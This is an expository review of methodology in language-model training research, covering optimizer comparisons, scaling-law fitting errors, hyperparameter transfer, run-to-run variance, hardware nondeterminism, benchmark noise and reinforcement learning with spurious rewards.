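In most controlled comparisons from 2026, Muon learns more from the same data. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tuned the learning rates of Muon and AdamW separately for each model size and amount of data. In models with 60 million parameters, Muon's loss was 0.03 to 0.20 lower than AdamW's. Muon leaves some parameters to AdamW and so has a second learning rate, which the researchers copied from the tuned AdamW run. In a check, copying this rate raised Muon's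 loss by at most 0.016, so it can't explain why Muon's loss was lower than AdamW's.

Muon's advantage over AdamW can disappear when the two are compared at equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) started both optimizers from matched initial weights on two language models and two vision models. Muon won every main comparison at equal data, but AdamW led on language at equal time because Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time. The experiment used Muon's reference software, and Wen and colleagues cite work in which better software cut the extra time per step to under 10%. The study also found that, with one setting drawn at random from each optimizer's list of candidates, Muon fell an expected 13.7% short of its best result, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. A laboratory that can try only one or two settings may therefore do better with AdamW, although these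 figures depend on which candidates were on the lists.

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, again found that ordinary Muon gave a speedup of only about 10% over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. When they replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant, the speedup rose to 20–30%. At 8 billion parameters, the new version's final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's. That comparison is weaker evidence because they chose the settings for both runs by hand, a practice their earlier paper had criticized.

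Papers still commonly compare optimizers under shared settings. *MONA* (2026) compares four optimizers "under identical settings", and *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) uses a weight decay of 0.1 for all six of its optimizers. The new variants in the second paper also take most of their settings from ordinary Muon. This probably favors Muon over the variants, so it is less worrying than giving a new method its own search for settings. However, readers still can't tell how the six optimizers would rank after tuning.

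### Small models need the widest search

Researchers can do more tuning with smaller models, but these models are also harder to tune. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters using randomly chosen settings. They measured the share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at each size. That share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million.

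If a researcher tries four random combinations, the chance that at least one is this good is about 28% at 4 million parameters and 73% at 134 million. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73%. Giving models of every size the same number of tries therefore makes small models look worse than they are and exaggerates the benefit of scale.

Trying too few combinations of training settings can hide a scaling law. Lourie and colleagues ran searches of different lengths on models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, fitted scaling laws to the results, and tested those laws on larger models. With 4 combinations per model size, they found no regular pattern. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit a law reliably. A clear but imprecise law appeared with 64, and an accurate one with 256. How they counted parameters and scheduled the learning rate also affected the precision, but less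 than the length of the search did.

A search this large takes less compute than its size suggests. If data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, and Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. By the same arithmetic, 256 runs at each of the four sizes used to fit the law use about a third as much compute as a single run at 1 billion parameters.

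Lourie and colleagues tried the approach on an old question about the Transformer, whether to normalize a layer's input (pre-norm) or normalize after adding its output back to the main stream (post-norm). Researchers took about three years to settle on pre-norm. At each of three model sizes, Lourie and colleagues tried 128 combinations of settings for pre-norm and between 128 and 512 for post-norm. Post-norm was harder to tune, and pre-norm improved faster with scale over the sizes tested. Post-norm got the larger search, so unequal effort can't explain why it lost. But when they let the two designs have different best possible losses, the fitted curves predicted that post-norm would eventually win. They chose pre-norm partly because the curves are most reliable near the data, and they already knew which answer the field had reached.

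Comparisons of large models still require tuning, even though large models have been found to be easier to tune. A margin of 0.1 bits per character is roughly 0.3 in loss per token, if a token has about four characters, and the differences between good optimizers are much smaller than that. Wen and colleagues found that moving one setting away from its best value could reverse the ranking of Muon, Soap and Mars at 520 million parameters.

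Lourie and colleagues also judge designs by loss alone, assuming that models trained on the same data with equal loss have equal abilities. Both of their designs fit this assumption on several benchmarks, but other designs may not. The sigmoid attention that Zhao and colleagues tested worsened benchmark scores far more than loss.

### Two rules for dividing compute

The best-known disagreement over scaling laws turned largely on settings like these. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for the best balance, and in 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a different one. Both have the form

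N* ∝ C^a

where C is the compute budget and N* is the best number of parameters. Kaplan's team got a = 0.88 from its measurements and 0.73 after a correction for batch size. Hoffmann's team got about 0.5. With 100 times the compute, an exponent of 0.73 means a model 29 times larger with 3.5 times the data, while 0.5 means 10 times as much of each. Developers followed Kaplan's rule for GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann's team then trained Chinchilla, a model with about 70 billion parameters, by its own rule, and it beat larger models that had used similar compute.

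Chinchilla's success didn't explain why the two rules differed. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters in a setup close to Kaplan's, then corrected one thing after another. These are their exponents on one web dataset:

| Setup | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
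| Count the computation in the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and one AdamW setting for each size, without decay | 0.50 |

Kaplan's team left the output layer out of its count of computation. That layer accounts for about 10% of the total in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest, so the omission distorted the slope. The team also used the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was nearly as much text as small models needed in total and more than some of them needed. The batches were also so large that small models took only a few hundred steps. Smaller batches worked better, but only after Porian and colleagues retuned β₂, which controls how much gradient history AdamW uses to estimate the typical size of a gradient.

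The learning-rate decay schedule, which Hoffmann's team had blamed, turned out to matter little. When Porian and colleagues corrected it, the exponent moved only from 0.60 to 0.57, and it reached 0.50 without any decay. They made their corrections in one particular order, and a different order might have changed the size of each step. The overall result looks solid because a second dataset gave a final exponent of 0.52 with no further tuning.

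*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) uses simulation to offer a simpler explanation. It assumes Chinchilla's formula is true, generates losses for models from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and excludes embedding layers from the parameter count, as Kaplan's team did. The fitted exponent is close to 0.73. Excluding embedding layers and using small models could therefore explain Kaplan's corrected figure without any problem in training. But the simulation assumes that Chinchilla's formula holds for models with under a thousand parameters, whereas Porian and colleagues measured the effects of warmup and tuning in real models.

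### An error in fitting the curve

Hoffmann's team had estimated its rule in three ways. One was to fit a formula for the loss L to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. For a fixed compute budget, the best balance is where a small percentage shift from data to parameters no longer lowers the loss, which gives a = β/(α + β).

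Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat this fit. They didn't have the original results, so they recovered 245 runs from the positions and colors of the dots in a published figure. After dropping five outliers, they got an exponent of 0.51, compared with 0.45 in the published fit, and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, compared with about 70. Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla at about 20, in line with the team's other two methods.

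The published range of uncertainty was also far too narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take around 600,000 training runs. A lead author of the original paper later confirmed that this happened because the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that the program stopped too early. The paper added further error by rounding the fitted β from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to change the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens.

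The mistake was in a calculation that runs on an ordinary computer, not in the language models, so other researchers could have found it without retraining anything if they had had the original losses and code. Chinchilla's main advice has survived. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, added errors to the parameter counts and found that the key results held even when the errors were sizable. It is less clear which formula is best. *Skaling* (2026) combines parts of both teams' formulas and predicts losses more accurately than Chinchilla's formula in most of its tests.

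### What scaling-law papers leave out

Few papers report enough information for this kind of check. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and recorded what each reported.

| Information provided | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the formula | 36 |
| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
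| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or checkpoints | 17 |

To see how much the missing details matter, Li and colleagues trained their own models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted scaling laws to them in many ways. The best learning rate was 0.004 for the smallest models and 0.001 for the largest. Using one rate for every size, instead of the best rate for each, changed the fitted law greatly.

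The choice of runs could also determine the recommended number of tokens per parameter. Fitting the scaling law only to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a recommendation below 18 for large budgets, while fitting it only to runs with at least 22 gave one above 22. Readers can't detect this effect if a paper doesn't list its runs.

Li and colleagues found that leaving embeddings out of the parameter count could change a scaling law substantially, while Lourie and colleagues got a reasonable law from each of six ways of counting parameters. These results don't necessarily conflict, because laws based on different counts can fit the data well and still imply different model sizes. Researchers therefore need to state how they counted parameters.

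### Carrying settings to larger models

Developers can't run hundreds of searches on a frontier model, so they tune small models and use the results to choose settings for the large one. They can fit a formula for the best learning rate, as Zhou and colleagues did, or scale the model in a way that keeps the best rate the same as the model grows.

The most popular scaling rule is the maximal update parameterization, or μP, which *Tensor Programs V* (2022) turned into a method for transferring settings. Each output of a layer is a sum over its inputs. The initial weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel, and the sum grows only with the square root of the layer's width. The changes training makes to the weights tend to line up with the inputs, so their contributions grow in proportion to the width. The same learning rate therefore has a bigger effect in a wider layer. With an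 optimizer such as AdamW, μP corrects for this by dividing the hidden layers' learning rate by the factor by which the width increases. A rate of 0.016 at width 256 becomes 0.001 at width 4,096.

The rule does not cover the length of training. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that μP carried the learning rate across widths, but that longer runs still needed lower rates. It therefore divides the rate by the cube root of training length, so a run eight times as long uses half the rate. A cube root is an exponent of about 0.33, close to the 0.351 for data in Zhou and colleagues' formula. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* also found that the best rate falls predictably as training gets longer.

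The theory behind μP may also be wrong for most of a training run. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) measured how well weight updates aligned with the inputs in Llama-style models. The dependence on width that μP assumes held only briefly at the start. After that, a wide model needed updates of about the same relative size as a narrow one.

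Weight decay explains why μP's rule of lowering the learning rate for wider models often works. In standard software, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate η times the weight decay λ. Late in training, the relative size of each weight update depends on this product. Lowering η without changing λ makes the updates too small, but if the developer raises λ by the same factor, the product stays constant and the learning rate transfers well. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mostly acts as extra warmup, and they could largely replace it with a longer warmup. Two papers that both report using μP may get different results because they treated weight decay differently.

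*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) offers another explanation: most of μP's benefit with AdamW comes from the higher learning rate it gives the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who tuned separate learning rates for the embedding layer and three other parts of their models and did no better than with one well-chosen rate for the whole model.

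They also made the largest direct comparison of the two approaches, on mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. At both sizes, the model that used the fitted formula scored higher than the μP model on English and Chinese knowledge tests. The μP models differed in their initial weights and weight decay as well as their learning rates, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences made this version of μP do worse.

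Fitted formulas can also be badly wrong. lucaslingle's blog series *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size* reports that one formula's prediction was off by a factor of four for a model with 4.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, partly because the small-scale search had tried learning rates and batch sizes spaced too far apart.

A new optimizer may need new transfer rules. According to *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, most existing rules were designed for optimizers older than Muon. Holding the norm of the weight matrices constant, as in the second paper by Wen and colleagues, seems to help. With the norm fixed, the best learning rate moved by a factor of only about 1.4 across a wide range of depths and widths, compared with 2 to 4 for ordinary AdamW and Muon. Those runs all used 10 billion tokens, so they don't test transfer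 across lengths of training.

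## Chance differences between identical training runs

Even when researchers fix the data, architecture and training settings, chance affects the result. They therefore need to know how much identical runs vary before they can attribute a difference between runs to a treatment.

### Three sources of chance

Identical training runs can differ by chance in their initial weights, the order of their training text and the rounding in their arithmetic. Setting the random seeds fixes the weights and the order, but not the small rounding differences that arise when many processors share a calculation.

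Computers store each number with a limited count of digits and round after every operation. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example in single precision, a format that keeps about seven digits:

(10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶

Both lines add the same three numbers. In the top line, the computer rounds 100,000,000.000001 to 100,000,000 and loses the small number. In the bottom one, the large numbers cancel first, so the small number remains.

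A graphics chip splits a long sum among many processors. In the fastest method, each processor adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change from run to run. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's model, this happens mainly in the backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change.

### How a rounding difference grows

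A difference in rounding changes a weight very slightly. The model then responds a little differently to the next batch of text, which changes the next update, and the two runs gradually diverge. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) tested this by training an image classifier twice with every source of chance fixed, but with a single bit of one starting weight changed in the second run. The two final networks were substantially different. This instability explains why each source of chance produces about as much variation as the others. Fixing the data order alone, for example, may hardly reduce the variation between runs.

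Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network partway through training, altered the copy and continued training both on identical batches. Changing a single weight near the start of training led the copy to a different solution, but the same change later did not. Longer warmup and wider networks reduced this sensitivity without removing it. The distance between the two sets of weights grew, but not exponentially as it would in a simple chaotic system. Most of these networks were far smaller than current language models, so the experiments don't show how long a frontier model stays sensitive to such changes.

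Networks with different weights can still perform equally well. To find out how much their scores vary, researchers have to repeat the training.

### Training that repeats exactly

Exact repetition of a training run, or bitwise reproducibility, requires the same code, data, settings and seeds, and the software must add numbers in the same order each time. If a run is interrupted, the software must also restore the random number generators and the position in the data. *Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang, 2023) is a Stanford codebase that does this, so the same configuration always gives the same result, even if the run stops and restarts from a checkpoint.

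A fixed order of addition can slow training because processors have to wait for one another. In FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, Qiang and colleagues found that a fixed order reduced the speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. They rescheduled the work to shorten the waits, which made the fixed-order version up to 1.28 times faster. If both maximum figures applied to the same case, that version would still be about 20% slower than the unordered one (0.621 × 1.28 = 0.79). But the attention backward pass is only one part of training, and a fixed order usually adds little overhead elsewhere. DeepSeek's engineers, who gave each processor its own space for partial sums and then added these in a fixed order, describe the overhead for their whole system as minimal.

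They wanted exact repetition mainly for debugging. If the loss suddenly jumps, engineers can replay the run and look for the cause. But repeating a run exactly, even a hundred times, doesn't show how much results would vary by chance.

### New chips, more machines and faulty hardware

A run that repeats exactly on one cluster may not do so on another. Nvidia's standard library for multiplying matrices selects from many programs based on the chip and the shape of the matrices. Two generations of chip may use different programs, and they also round differently within a calculation (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, 2026). Chips also have different numbers of processors, so software divides the same job into different pieces (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024).

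Changing the number of machines can have the same effect. If two chips share a sum of eight numbers, each adds four and they combine the results. With four chips, each adds two, so the rounding happens at different points. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a remedy for chips that share a layer, which uses the same tree of additions however many chips there are. A team needs software like this to move a run to a larger cluster without changing the numbers.

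Chips can also produce a wrong number without reporting an error, a fault called silent data corruption. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. Their software gave identical results on all healthy machines, so any difference had to come from a fault.

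During pretraining, the loss on the faulty machines looked nearly identical to that on the healthy one, but their weights drifted away from the healthy machine's. One faulty machine matched the healthy one exactly until about step 450, then drifted quickly. Most of the faulty machines drifted at similar rates, although some made errors far more often than others. This suggests that a fault mainly starts the drift and that training then enlarges it.

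When the researchers fine-tuned a model on these machines, the faults usually changed no more answers than a new shuffle of the data did. On MathQA, a new shuffle changed 57% of the answers but moved accuracy only from 37.2% to 38.8%. The exception was one machine, where the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning and the resulting model scored zero on a reading test.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) recompute the latest training step whenever they detect a suspicious update, which reduced the damage from corruption in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that errors in attention queries and keys do more lasting damage than errors elsewhere, even though errors elsewhere cause larger jumps in loss. A normal-looking loss curve therefore doesn't rule out a fault that affected only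 one of the runs being compared.

### Repeating the whole of pretraining

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 versions of BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in missing words, varying the initial weights and data order. They wanted to distinguish properties of one set of weights from properties of the training procedure that produced it. The original BERT beat all 25 on one language task but did worse than them on a question-answering test, so researchers who studied only the original could have mistaken its peculiarities for effects of the training procedure. The new runs also used slightly different settings from the original and a newer copy of the data, so chance may not explain the whole difference.

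In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues did the same for models that predict the next token. They used EleutherAI's Pythia recipe at five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and added nine runs at each size to the existing one, for ten seeds per size and 50 runs in total. Each seed set both the initial weights and the data order, so the suite can't show which matters more.

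Training was mostly stable. Larger models did better regardless of the seed, and models of every size began to pick up linguistic information at about the same step. Individual answers were less stable, and two models with the same score can get different questions right. Agreement between runs with different seeds was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

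The outliers were the runs with seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. Their loss spiked during training, and they finished more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Their weight statistics became unusual long before their scores fell, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably.

Two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, were outliers, while none at the smaller sizes were. A researcher who trained only one model at that size could easily have gotten a bad run and blamed the treatment. Ten runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, and the suite doesn't show whether the rate keeps rising in larger models. Still, the two outliers are a good reason to publish every run's score, because an average can hide an occasional failure.

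### Skills that only some seeds learn

Some skills seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Researchers disagree about whether models really gain new abilities at some threshold or whether all-or-nothing scoring makes gradual progress look sudden. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that chance explains many of the jumps.

Researchers trained small Transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into two clusters: those that had learned a general method and those that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, although one-layer models never succeeded. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method alone can't explain them.

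In a hypothetical example, 20% of training runs learn a skill at a small model size, 50% at a medium size and 80% at a large size. Successful runs score 70 and the others score 5, so the average score rises steadily with size, from 18 to 37.5 to 57. But a laboratory that trains one model per size has a 32% chance of getting scores of 5, 5 and 70 (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8), and would probably report that the skill emerges at the large size.

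Repeating full pretraining hundreds of times would cost too much, so to study larger models, Zhao and colleagues started from pretrained ones. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with random weights, then continued training it on news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mix of the two. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, one cluster of models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format, while the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, the models consistently scored around or above 25%. These models were relearning a format after some of their layers had been reset, so the results are weaker evidence about pretraining from scratch than the addition experiments are about addition.

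### A benefit that depended on the setup

Training on artificial strings of brackets before ordinary pretraining reportedly saves up to 33% of the training tokens. That figure came from one run of a model with 1 billion parameters. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* tested the method on six languages with four kinds of bracket string, two tokenizers and three seeds. For the smallest models, this gave 24 combinations of language and bracket string with each tokenizer:

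| Tokenizer | Gain in all three runs | Mixed | Loss in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 | 5 | 14 | 5 |

If the brackets made no difference and each run were equally likely to gain or lose, each row would be about 3, 18 and 3. The Gemma results are fairly close to that, while the Llama results are much better. The combinations share control runs, so they aren't independent, and a formal test would need to account for that. English did best, with consistent gains in seven of its eight combinations.

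The tokenizer may have changed the bracket training. The researchers wrote each bracket as a number, and Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so the models with that tokenizer saw a different pattern. The claim that bracket training helps is therefore too general, even for models this small.

The evidence from larger runs is more favorable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, nine of 12 combinations of model size and data mix gained at least 0.6 points. An extra 500 steps on ordinary text helped little, so the gains didn't come from longer training alone. These runs used batches of 512 sequences instead of 32, which makes each update less noisy and may explain the steadier results. But the researchers repeated only one combination with three seeds. Synthetic pre-pretraining seems likely to help on average at this scale, but it's still unclear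 how often it would help a particular setup.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a treatment raises a score by 1 point, and runs that differ only in their seeds have a standard deviation of 1 point. This much noise is realistic, given the variation between seeds that Allen-Zhu found. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. With σ for the standard deviation and δ for the effect, the number of runs n in each arm of the experiment is about

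n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If σ and δ are both 1, n is 15.7, so the researcher needs 16 runs with the treatment and 16 without. The largest Canon-layer runs cost roughly $100,000 each, so 32 of them would cost about $3.2 million. Detecting a half-point effect would take four times as many runs. With three runs per arm, the researcher could reliably detect only effects of about 2.3 points or more.

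Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. The researcher gives one treated run and one untreated run the same seeds and data order, then analyzes the difference in score within each pair. If a particular data order raises both scores, subtracting one from the other removes the shared increase. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between paired scores, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the number of pairs needed in this example is 15.7(1 − ρ).

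| Correlation between paired scores | Pairs | Total runs | Cost at $100,000 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 32 | $3.2 million |
| 0.25 | 12 | 24 | $2.4 million |
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 | $1.6 million |
| 0.75 | 4 | 8 | $0.8 million |

These numbers apply if the researcher already knows the standard deviation. If it has to be estimated from the same runs, the experiment needs about 17 runs per arm without pairing, or 10 pairs at a correlation of 0.5.

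Using the same seeds for two runs doesn't guarantee that their results will be correlated. A treatment changes the updates from the first step, and training can then amplify the difference until the chance variation in one run has little relation to that in the other. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found in an economic simulation that pairing helped when the outcomes were positively correlated and was no better than independent runs when they weren't. Two architectures may not be able to share initial weights. For comparisons that can't be paired, Sellam and colleagues recommend assuming a correlation of zero, which is the cautious choice unless the true correlation is negative.

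Measuring the correlation also takes many runs. If ten pairs show a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.2 and 0.9. Researchers can train more pairs of small models, but then have to assume that large models behave the same way. Pairing is still worth trying because it requires no extra training when a team already plans to train both arms.

*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) is unusual in using three seeds for nearly every setting at 360 million, 1.3 billion and 3.1 billion parameters. At two of the three training lengths, one variant improved the loss with some seeds and worsened it with others, so a single run could have made it look helpful or harmful. Another variant worsened the loss with every seed at all three lengths.

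Teams that can't repeat every training run can repeat a few to estimate how much results vary by chance. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) repeated training for five tokenizers and pooled the variation between seeds. For its main comparisons, it required a difference of about twice the standard deviation expected for the difference between two identical runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the threshold is about 2.8 points. This rule prevents most false positives but would miss a real 1-point effect about nine times in ten.

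Detecting a large effect takes few runs. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text by training models with 400 million parameters, using five seeds for each corpus. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and every run on the better corpus scored higher than every run on the other. By the formula above, two runs per corpus would have been enough to detect this difference. However, the researchers measured seed variation only at their smallest model size.

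The error bars in many papers show how much a score might change with a different sample of test questions, but don't include variation between identical training runs. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between runs was about twice as large as the sampling error. Adding test questions reduces the sampling error but not the variation between runs.

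### Choosing benchmarks with less noise

Researchers can also reduce the number of runs they need by choosing a better measurement. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) define a benchmark's signal as the score gap between the best and worst models trained with similar compute, and its noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints. Both are divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise expresses the kind of comparison that Magnusson and colleagues made with DataDecide as a single number.

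Suppose scores across models range from 40 to 50 on one benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and from 30 to 45 on another, with a standard deviation of 3. The second benchmark has a wider range, but its ratio of range to standard deviation is only 5, compared with 20 for the first. If these standard deviations also hold between seeds, detecting a difference of one-tenth of the range takes 4 runs per arm on the first benchmark and 63 on the second.

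Using checkpoints from a single run saves a lot of compute. To check that they are a reasonable substitute for seeds, Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks that were noisy between checkpoints also tended to be noisy between these runs (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 is a perfect fit). Checkpoints can therefore help researchers choose a benchmark. But a strong correlation doesn't mean that the two kinds of noise are equally large, so researchers shouldn't use the checkpoint figure directly in a sample-size calculation.

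They then used the DataDecide models to test whether a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio predicts how often small models rank training corpora in the same order as large ones. The ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the rankings agreed. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor.

Three changes improved the measurements:

- Keeping only the subtasks with the best ratios helped even though it left fewer questions. A selection of 16 MMLU subjects predicted the large models' ranking 2.6 percentage points more often than the full test.
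- Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints raised agreement on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. It removes fluctuation within a run, but the luck of that run's seed remains.
- Replacing accuracy with bits per byte, a measure of how unlikely the model finds the correct answer, helped most on mathematics and code. On one set of mathematics problems, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6 and agreement from 51% to 90%.

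The agreement figures compare small and large models on the same measure, so the 90% means that the small models' results predicted which corpus would give the better bits per byte. That corpus isn't necessarily the one whose models would solve more problems. A high ratio doesn't establish construct validity either, because practice questions in some of the corpora would also spread out the scores.

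## Experiments that start from a released base model

Most university groups can't afford to repeat pretraining, so they download a base model, train it further with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and report how much its scores rise. Every arm of such an experiment starts from the same weights, so pretraining can't cause a difference between the arms, though it can determine how large the difference is. The effect τ that König and colleagues define is specific to a recipe ψ, and here most of ψ is text that the model's developer has not disclosed.

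A base model's hidden training history can mislead researchers in two ways. A method may work only on models trained on a certain kind of data, which is a problem of external validity. A score may also rise because further training brings out something the model already had, such as memorized answers, when the researcher meant to measure a new skill. This is a problem of construct validity, and repeating the experiment on the same base model won't fix it.

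### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

Both problems came up in research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this method, a model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise.

GRPO, the usual algorithm in the studies below, then compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in above-average answers more probable and those in below-average answers less probable. To keep these changes small, a clipping rule cancels any update that would move a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction, such as 20%.

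### Random rewards that raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced rewards based on checked answers with progressively worse reward signals. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with each signal and kept the other settings constant. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems.

| Reward | Which answers earn it | Gain on MATH500, in points |
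|---|---|---|
| Correct | those that match the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | those that match the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | those that match a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | half of all answers, by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | those with something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

The wrong-label arm used only the questions that the model usually got wrong, so its training questions also differed from those in the other arms.

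The random arm serves as a placebo, because a coin toss carries no information about mathematics. Training on correct answers gained 29.1 points over the untrained model and 7.7 over the placebo, and the second figure is a better estimate of what the correct answers contributed. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the gains were 15.3 points with correct rewards and 10.2 with random ones. Correct rewards had a clearer advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. On that test, where a single question is worth 3.3 points, the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

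Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. Wrong labels still helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct answers, and spurious rewards did little for Llama 3 models or made them worse. Comparing rewards within one model is a controlled experiment, but comparing model families is observational. Even the prompts differed, since the Qwen2.5-Math models had their official system prompt and the others had none.

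### A habit that training strengthens

To explain the gains, Shao and colleagues looked at how Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves problems. In 65% of its MATH500 answers, the model wrote Python code and then made up the output, since it could not run the code. It was right in 61% of the answers with code and 28% of those without. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 96%. Averaged across the different rewards, 58% of the accuracy gain came from problems where the model switched from words to code.

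When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin by saying it would use Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they withheld the format reward from answers that contained code, that reward no longer helped. But the wrong-label reward raised MATH500 scores just as much with code excluded, so writing code can't be the only habit involved. They suggest that training also reduces repetition.

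Random rewards can reinforce whatever a model was already very likely to write, because GRPO clips its updates. GRPO compares rewards within a group, so without clipping, random rewards would push a token's probability up as often as down, for an average of zero. Above an upper limit, clipping cancels the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones, and below a lower limit it does the opposite. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping restrains it in both directions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token at 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only bias it upward.

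Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. None of these runs gave a reliable gain over 650 steps, though performance rose with some seeds and fell with others by chance. In the first version, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they give clipping as the main explanation and add that gains from random rewards may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

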